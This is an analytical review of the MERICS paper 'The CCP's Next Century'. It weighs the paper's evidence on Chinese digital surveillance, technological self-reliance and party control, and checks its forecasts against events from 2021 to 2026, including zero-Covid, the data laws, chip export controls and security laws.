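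ICIJ, an international consortium of investigative journalists, published the bulletin in 2019. The Chinese embassy in London called the leaked files "pure fabrication and fake news". James Mulvenon, an American specialist in authenticating classified Chinese documents, found that the files matched the official templates in every respect.

The evidence is weaker for Mulvenon's claim that the platform replaces human judgment with artificial intelligence. Human Rights Watch could not inspect the central system, and thought it might be less sophisticated than the authorities claimed. Under the bulletin, local forces must visit homes and question people, and prefectures choose between detention, "training" and surveillance according to each person's labels. Officials still made the decisions, but under heavy pressure to act on whatever list the platform gave them.

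Drinhausen and Lee write that technology "contributed to" the extra-legal detention of more than a million people since 2016. Human Rights Watch, the source they cite, gave credible estimates of up to one million people in the camps at the time. A running total could well be higher than the number held at any one moment, but they do not explain the difference. The bulletin, which they do not cite, would have been better evidence that the platform's lists led directly to detention.

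### Self-reliance and its limits

The party's digital plans depend partly on technology bought from abroad. In 2016 Xi said the country's "greatest hidden danger lies in core technologies being under the control of others". Chinese leaders had been worried since Edward Snowden revealed how far American intelligence agencies could reach into foreign networks, possibly with the help of American technology firms. US export controls against Huawei and other companies also made them fear losing supplies altogether. In October 2020 the party leadership declared self-reliance in science and technology a "strategic support" for national development.

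Drinhausen and Lee describe two main policies. "Dual circulation" stimulates economic activity within China so that growth depends less on the outside world. The demand that technology be "secure and controllable" makes foreign suppliers follow Chinese rules. Companies were also adapting. Huawei had begun investing in smaller Chinese firms that might replace its foreign suppliers. The state guidance fund for semiconductors served the same purpose.

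Yet complete independence was unrealistic for China because modern digital products are so complex and their supply chains so international, and Drinhausen and Lee thought the party understood this. Chinese companies also needed to send data across borders, while Chinese law required much of that data to stay in the country. The government was testing special transfer rules in pilot zones, but the paper called these only a partial solution. Xi's broader answer was to make global production depend more on China, so that other countries would hesitate to cut it off. Drinhausen and Lee doubted that the party would resolve the conflict between control and openness by 2035.

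The boldest judgment in "The CCP's Next Century" is that China was "probably capable of self-sufficiency in most fields", though at a lower level of performance than the world's leading companies. The paper cites no source for this. It also says that firms from the United States and its allies often dominated the more complex components and the patents. Both statements can be true if self-sufficiency means making do with older technology. But performance is the whole point of advanced chips, and a country that can only make slower ones still has the weakness Xi complained about.

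Artificial intelligence has a modest place in the chapter. The table of goals from the five-year plan lists it as one of nine key technologies, alongside blockchain and virtual reality. The plan called for specialised chips, deep learning, algorithmic decision-making and the recognition of speech, images and video. Elsewhere, Drinhausen and Lee write that officials hoped AI would help them predict risks and police cities, and that the government intended to regulate it. They report no results from any AI system and do not use the term when describing the Xinjiang platform.

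### How strong is the evidence?

The chapter's official statistics are good evidence of how far digital technology had spread. There is little reason to doubt that China had close to a billion internet users and some 819,000 5G base stations, even though the state has an interest in presenting its progress favourably. The human rights research on Xinjiang is also strong, because the app's code and the leaked bulletin support each other. Five-year plans and regulations are reliable evidence of what the leadership wanted, but much weaker evidence of what local officials achieved.

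The outside estimates are the weakest part. Grünberg and colleagues' infographic gives China more than 560 million surveillance cameras in 2021, over half the world's total. It credits the Wall Street Journal for the number but does not list the newspaper among its sources. The figure was a projection, and other estimates differed. Human Rights Watch cites a market research firm that counted 176 million cameras in public and private spaces in 2016 and expected 626 million by 2020. A total also does not show what the cameras can do. When Chongxin county in north-western China sought nearly 400 new cameras in 2019, it listed only five as compatible with facial recognition.

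Drinhausen and Lee also write that the government spent around USD 6.6 billion on censorship in 2020. This figure is an estimate by Fedasiuk, who used 85 budget documents, most from 2020 and the rest from 2019. He calculated average budgets for the cyberspace commissions and police at each level of government and multiplied them by the number of provinces, cities and counties. The estimate therefore measures budgeted rather than actual spending. About three quarters of it comes from a police budget line called "informatization construction", which is broad enough to include technology that has little to do with censorship. But the central regulator does not publish its budget and some police forces keep theirs secret, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

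"The CCP's Next Century" treats this spending as a sign of the party's insecurity and argues that the security network takes money that could go to welfare or education. But USD 6.6 billion is less than seven dollars a year for each internet user, a small sum for a government of China's size, and censorship may be one of its cheaper means of control.

In several places Drinhausen and Lee also treat government plans as achievements. They state that cameras cover most public spaces. Batke and Ohlberg, whom they cite on surveillance, report that full coverage of "key public spaces" was a target for the end of 2020, and warn that purchases are an imperfect guide to what officials install or how well it works. The chapter's conclusion calls the whole system "resource-intensive but effective", which is hard to reconcile with its remark about low automation. The system may still be effective, since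 people who believe they are being watched tend to be careful, but Drinhausen and Lee do not make that argument.

The largest gap in the argument is evidence of public support. Drinhausen and Lee show that online services saved people time and that the party hoped to gain their trust in return, but they offer no evidence that it did. They also say, again without a source, that China's success against Covid-19 made widespread surveillance legitimate in the public's eyes. A 2019 opt-in online survey reported by Batke and Ohlberg found more divided opinions. About two thirds of respondents agreed that facial recognition had made public places such as stations and schools safer, but 57 per cent worried that someone could track their movements and 80 per cent feared that their data was poorly protected.

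## How the paper was received and how its claims held up, 2021 to 2026

MERICS launched the paper on 15 June 2021 with a 90-minute online seminar and invited an outside commentator for each of the three main chapters. Meg Rithmire of Harvard Business School responded to Grünberg, Rogier Creemers of Leiden University to Drinhausen, and Wolfgang Niedermark, a board member of the Federation of German Industries, to Legarda. The MERICS event page (2021) lists the speakers but does not summarise their comments. They were sensible but hardly hostile choices. Rithmire had helped to coin the term "party-state capitalism", and Drinhausen and Lee cite Creemers's work in their notes.

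Most of the other known publicity came from MERICS. In June and July 2021 it released podcasts with Huotari, Drinhausen and Legarda, as well as interviews in which outside scholars discussed the party but did not review the paper. No full review or official Chinese response is known. Their absence is not evidence of agreement, since think-tank papers seldom get reviews and Beijing had already sanctioned the institute in March.

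Some later writing resembles the paper but does not independently support it. The summary of a chapter listed under Hillman and Ji (2025), in *Digital Power*, describes party leaders as "advancing digitalization forcefully". Grünberg's introduction uses the same phrase, and the surrounding sentences are nearly identical, so the chapter probably derives from the MERICS work. The idea of party-state capitalism also remained in use, but the credit for that belongs to Rithmire and her co-authors. Rithmire wrote on the party and capitalism for a Carnegie Endowment volume (2025).

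### A different view of shocks

The closest thing to an independent counter-argument was *CCP's Ambitions and Challenges at Its Centennial* (2021), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. It covers much of the same ground, including the concentration of power around Xi, the lack of a successor and the trade measures against Australia. But it concludes that centralisation makes policy mistakes and instability more likely, whereas Grünberg thought the party-state was getting better at handling sudden crises.

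The commission relied heavily on testimony from Jacqueline Deal, who argued that officials who fear punishment avoid decisions and hide bad news. Xi gains more direct control over policy but hears less criticism, so the state becomes more likely to "charge ahead in the wrong direction". Deal's precedent was the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrialisation drive, which led to famine while senior officials did not dare tell him it was failing. She testified in January 2021, before the MERICS paper came out, so she was not responding to it.

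Her argument challenges the core of the anti-fragile thesis. A government can emerge stronger from a crisis only if it finds out what went wrong, and the centralisation and constant pressure on officials that Grünberg describes make that harder. However, the commission writes for a Congress that is wary of China, and the end of zero-Covid in 2022 was a much better test than a famine sixty years earlier.

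### Zero-Covid

In mid-2021, China's handling of the pandemic looked like the party's best evidence for its system. "The CCP's Next Century" counted it as a success. GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, also described the response as effective and noted that the party was using it to present itself as the winner of a competition between systems. That August, Jane Duckett, a specialist in Chinese social policy, told MERICS that the pandemic had strengthened the party.

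The zero-Covid policy relied on health codes, phone apps whose colour determined whether a person could travel or enter a building. The codes helped officials contain the early variants, but Omicron spread too quickly. Shanghai, a city of about 25 million people, spent roughly two months in lockdown in the spring of 2022. In June, officials in Zhengzhou turned the codes of more than 1,300 people red, mainly to stop them from protesting over frozen bank deposits. The city later punished five officials. The episode supports Drinhausen and Lee's point that a system built for public services can also be used for political control, and it shows how few safeguards there were against local abuse.

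In late November a fire in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people, and many Chinese suspected that lockdown barriers had delayed rescuers. Protesters gathered in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, holding up blank sheets of paper. Some in Shanghai called on Xi to step down. On 7 December the government abandoned most of its testing and lockdown rules, and six days later it shut down the national app that recorded people's travel.

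The government had not prepared for the wave of infections that followed. Many elderly people had not had a booster dose, and fever medicine ran short. The government reported about 60,000 Covid deaths in hospitals over the next five weeks. Hong Xiao and colleagues, writing in *JAMA Network Open* in 2023, estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in the first two months. They extrapolated this figure from obituaries at Chinese universities and internet search data, so it is uncertain, but the official count left out deaths at home.

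This is hard to reconcile with an anti-fragile system. The leadership had almost three years to vaccinate the old and plan a way out, but it kept to a policy that had worked in 2020 until well after it stopped working, much as Deal's argument would predict. Still, the party changed course within days once it decided to, and the protests did not threaten its rule. The system proved durable, but there is little sign that it came out stronger. Its surveillance network failed to prevent the protests, though police later used phone data to trace people who had taken part.

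Grünberg had expected Xi to remain unchallenged for at least another term. In October 2022, weeks before the protests, the party gave Xi a third term as general secretary and appointed a new Standing Committee of his close allies, none of them an obvious successor. Within a year Xi had removed his new foreign and defence ministers, Qin Gang and Li Shangfu, which suggests that choosing loyalists did not protect him from unpleasant surprises.

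MERICS also introduced a study called "Shaky China" in the podcast episode *Analyzing scenarios for Xi Jinping's third term, with Bernhard Bartsch*. The study set out five paths the country could take over the following five years. Exploring scenarios does not amount to a retraction, but the study's title contrasts sharply with the phrase "anti-fragile China".

### An economy that did not overtake America's

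Grünberg's plainest forecast was that China's economy was "set to overtake the United States in only a few years' time". He cited no source, but it was a common view. The Centre for Economics and Business Research, a London consultancy, had predicted in December 2020 that this would happen in 2028.

China's economy had not overtaken America's at market exchange rates by the end of 2026, and the gap had grown. According to World Bank figures, Chinese output was about three quarters of American output in 2021 and less than two thirds in 2024. Much of the change came from American inflation, stagnant Chinese prices and a weaker yuan. China's economy still grew faster in real terms, according to official statistics. Adjusted for price differences between the two countries, it had already passed the American economy several years before the paper appeared, so Grünberg must have meant market exchange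 rates.

The property slump also did real damage. In 2020 regulators limited borrowing by heavily indebted developers, and in 2021 Evergrande, one of the largest, defaulted. House prices and construction fell for years afterwards. The government had acted to head off a financial crisis, which fits Grünberg's claim that party leaders accept economic losses for the sake of stability, but he did not expect the losses to be so large. Huotari came closer to anticipating them, listing the financial system's high debt among China's main weaknesses.

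MERICS returned to the comparison in *The party knows best* (2023). A chart titled "Economic competition for the world's top spot" shows past and projected Chinese GDP relative to that of the United States.

### Private firms after Ant

The campaign against large private companies widened soon after the paper came out. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi sold shares in New York, the internet regulator ordered app stores to remove its app. A year later it fined Didi about 8 billion yuan for breaking data laws. The government also ordered companies that tutored children in school subjects to become non-profit organisations in July 2021, which nearly eliminated a large industry. Grünberg had predicted tougher regulation with political aims, but nothing this drastic.

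Grünberg was right that the party would not nationalise Alibaba, Tencent or Huawei; it found cheaper ways to gain influence. In January 2023 the Financial Times reported that a fund linked to the internet regulator had taken 1 per cent of an Alibaba media subsidiary. Such "golden shares" can come with a board seat and a say over content. Grünberg had already described small state shareholdings as a way for the party to learn what was happening inside private firms.

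The pressure on private firms then eased. Regulators closed the Ant case in July 2023 with a fine of about 7 billion yuan. In February 2025 Xi held a televised meeting with business leaders, and Jack Ma sat in the front row. A law to promote the private economy took effect that May. It promised private firms fair access to markets and finance, and confirmed the party's leadership over the effort.

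This swing only partly fits the steady movement towards more control that Grünberg's chapter describes. The party kept its instruments of control throughout but used them less. Rithmire offers a better explanation. In a conversation published in *Party-State Capitalism* (Kardon and Rithmire 2025), she describes markets as useful tools of government that also produce instability, which party leaders abhor and try to contain by controlling entrepreneurs. If she is right, the party will tend to loosen its grip when growth is weak and tighten it when businesses seem too powerful.

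Rithmire, Pearson and Tsai also argue in their later book, *The State and Capitalism in China* (2023), that the model's roots predate Xi. Company law, for example, has provided for party organisations inside firms since 1993. If they are right, Grünberg gives Xi too much credit for creating the system, and a successor would be less likely to dismantle it.

The government kept using state guidance funds despite a corruption scandal. In the summer of 2022 anti-corruption investigators detained several executives connected with the national semiconductor fund, including the former head of the company that managed its money. In May 2024 the government set up a third round of the fund with 344 billion yuan, more than either of the first two. The leadership evidently thought the funds were worth the waste that Grünberg described.

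### The data laws of 2021

Drinhausen and Lee had expected new data rules to bind companies more tightly than the state. China issued the first of these rules, the Data Security Law, on 10 June 2021, before MERICS presented the paper. The law took effect on 1 September. In a briefing published before that date, MERICS (2021) described the law's purpose as protecting data while supporting the digitalisation of the economy, society and party-led government.

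The Personal Information Protection Law, which followed in November, confirmed the paper's forecast. It applies to government bodies, which may collect only the information they need for their legal duties, but they do not have to inform people if doing so would impede those duties. A company that seriously breaks the law can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of its yearly revenue, while a government body can be ordered by its superiors to correct the problem and the officials responsible can be disciplined.

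The state did not carefully protect the data it collected. In the summer of 2022, an anonymous seller offered a database said to contain Shanghai police records on a billion people. Reporters telephoned some of the people listed in a sample, who confirmed their details. The full size of the leak remains unproven, but it shows a risk of smart governance that Drinhausen and Lee mention only briefly. When a government gathers data in one place, thieves need to break into only that place to steal it.

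"The CCP's Next Century" also raised concerns about the conflict between control over data and the need to send it abroad. European industry associations and government delegations repeatedly told Beijing that its data laws were driving a costly economic decoupling, according to the Hinrich Foundation, which studies trade. In March 2024 China's internet regulator exempted many routine transfers, such as those for hotel bookings or staff management. Even so, the foundation finds that Beijing has considerably strengthened its control over data flows. So far the party has eased the conflict for businesses but has not resolved it.

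### Export controls, chips and AI

In June 2021 Drinhausen and Lee saw "little sign of a coordinated technological blockade" against China. This was accurate at the time but soon became outdated. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Japan and the Netherlands, home to most of the other important equipment makers, introduced their own controls in 2023. The three governments had coordinated, though not completely, and the US later wavered. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

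The controls slowed Chinese chipmakers but did not stop them. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a processor that SMIC had made in China, using a process comparable to one that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had brought into mass production in 2018. "The CCP's Next Century" had predicted something close to this, self-sufficiency at a lower level of performance. It also predicted that Chinese companies facing a blockade would not be confined to their home market. Huawei's revenue fell by almost 30 per cent in 2021 and had nearly returned to its 2020 peak by 2024, but about 70 per cent of its 2024 revenue came from China.

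Xi's plan to make other countries depend on China worked better than the paper led readers to expect. In 2025 Beijing restricted exports of rare earths, metals needed to make magnets, cars and weapons. After Trump and Xi met that October, China suspended its newest restrictions for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its own export controls to thousands of Chinese subsidiaries.

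Chinese AI developers have come closer to the leaders in their field than Chinese chipmakers have. In January 2025, DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests. "The CCP's Next Century" predicted that Chinese products would trail the leaders, and DeepSeek's model did, but only by months.

DeepSeek built its system on an earlier model that it had trained on Nvidia chips, so the system does not show that China has become self-sufficient in AI. A laboratory that comes close to the leaders using foreign hardware can still be vulnerable to losing access to that hardware.

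The paper had not considered that chatbots can produce political statements no censor has seen. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, companies offering chatbots to the Chinese public must uphold "core socialist values" and are responsible for what their systems generate. The government had long used the same arrangement for social media.

### Security laws and their reach

Legarda's forecasts held up best. She expected the list of 16 types of national security to grow, and official lists later had 20, adding finance, food, data and artificial intelligence. In May 2025, the Chinese government published its first white paper on national security, which Legarda and Drinhausen discussed on the MERICS podcast.

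The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law soon followed, adopted on the same day as the Data Security Law. It gave Beijing a legal basis for measures like those it had taken against MERICS. A revised Counter-Espionage Law took effect in July 2023 and extended the definition of spying to cover any documents or data "related to national security and interests". Hong Kong passed its own security law in March 2024.

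The reach of these laws beyond China's borders also grew. In July 2023 the Hong Kong police offered rewards of HK$1 million each for information leading to the arrest of eight activists living in Britain, the United States and Australia. This is stronger evidence for Legarda's argument than the case she used in 2021, in which the police arrested the suspect inside China. But offering rewards does not show that the police can arrest people abroad, and Western governments condemned the warrants. The law affects such people mainly by making travel dangerous and putting pressure on their relatives in Hong Kong.

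The change also affected foreign companies in China. In March 2023 the authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained five Chinese employees. The same month they detained an employee of the Japanese drugmaker Astellas, whom a court sentenced in 2025 to three and a half years in prison for espionage. These cases supported Legarda's earlier warning that people would have to reconsider the risks of travelling to China.

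She was also right that China's sanctions of March 2021 would be damaging. By June the European Parliament had put ratification of the investment agreement on hold until China lifted the sanctions, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Cold War 2.0?* (2021), a review of writing on the conflict with China. The agreement was still frozen when China lifted its sanctions on members of the parliament four years later.

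Australia is the main exception to Legarda's prediction that tensions would keep escalating as long as the party treated every issue as a matter of national security. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission found as early as 2021 that Chinese trade pressure on Australia had limited effect and that Australian sellers had generally been able to divert their exports. After a change of government in Canberra in 2022, the party kept its security doctrine but decided that the dispute was no longer worth the trouble. Beijing gradually withdrew the measures, removing its tariffs on barley in 2023 and on wine in 2024. Australia suspended its complaints at the World Trade Organization but kept its ban on Huawei equipment in 5G networks.
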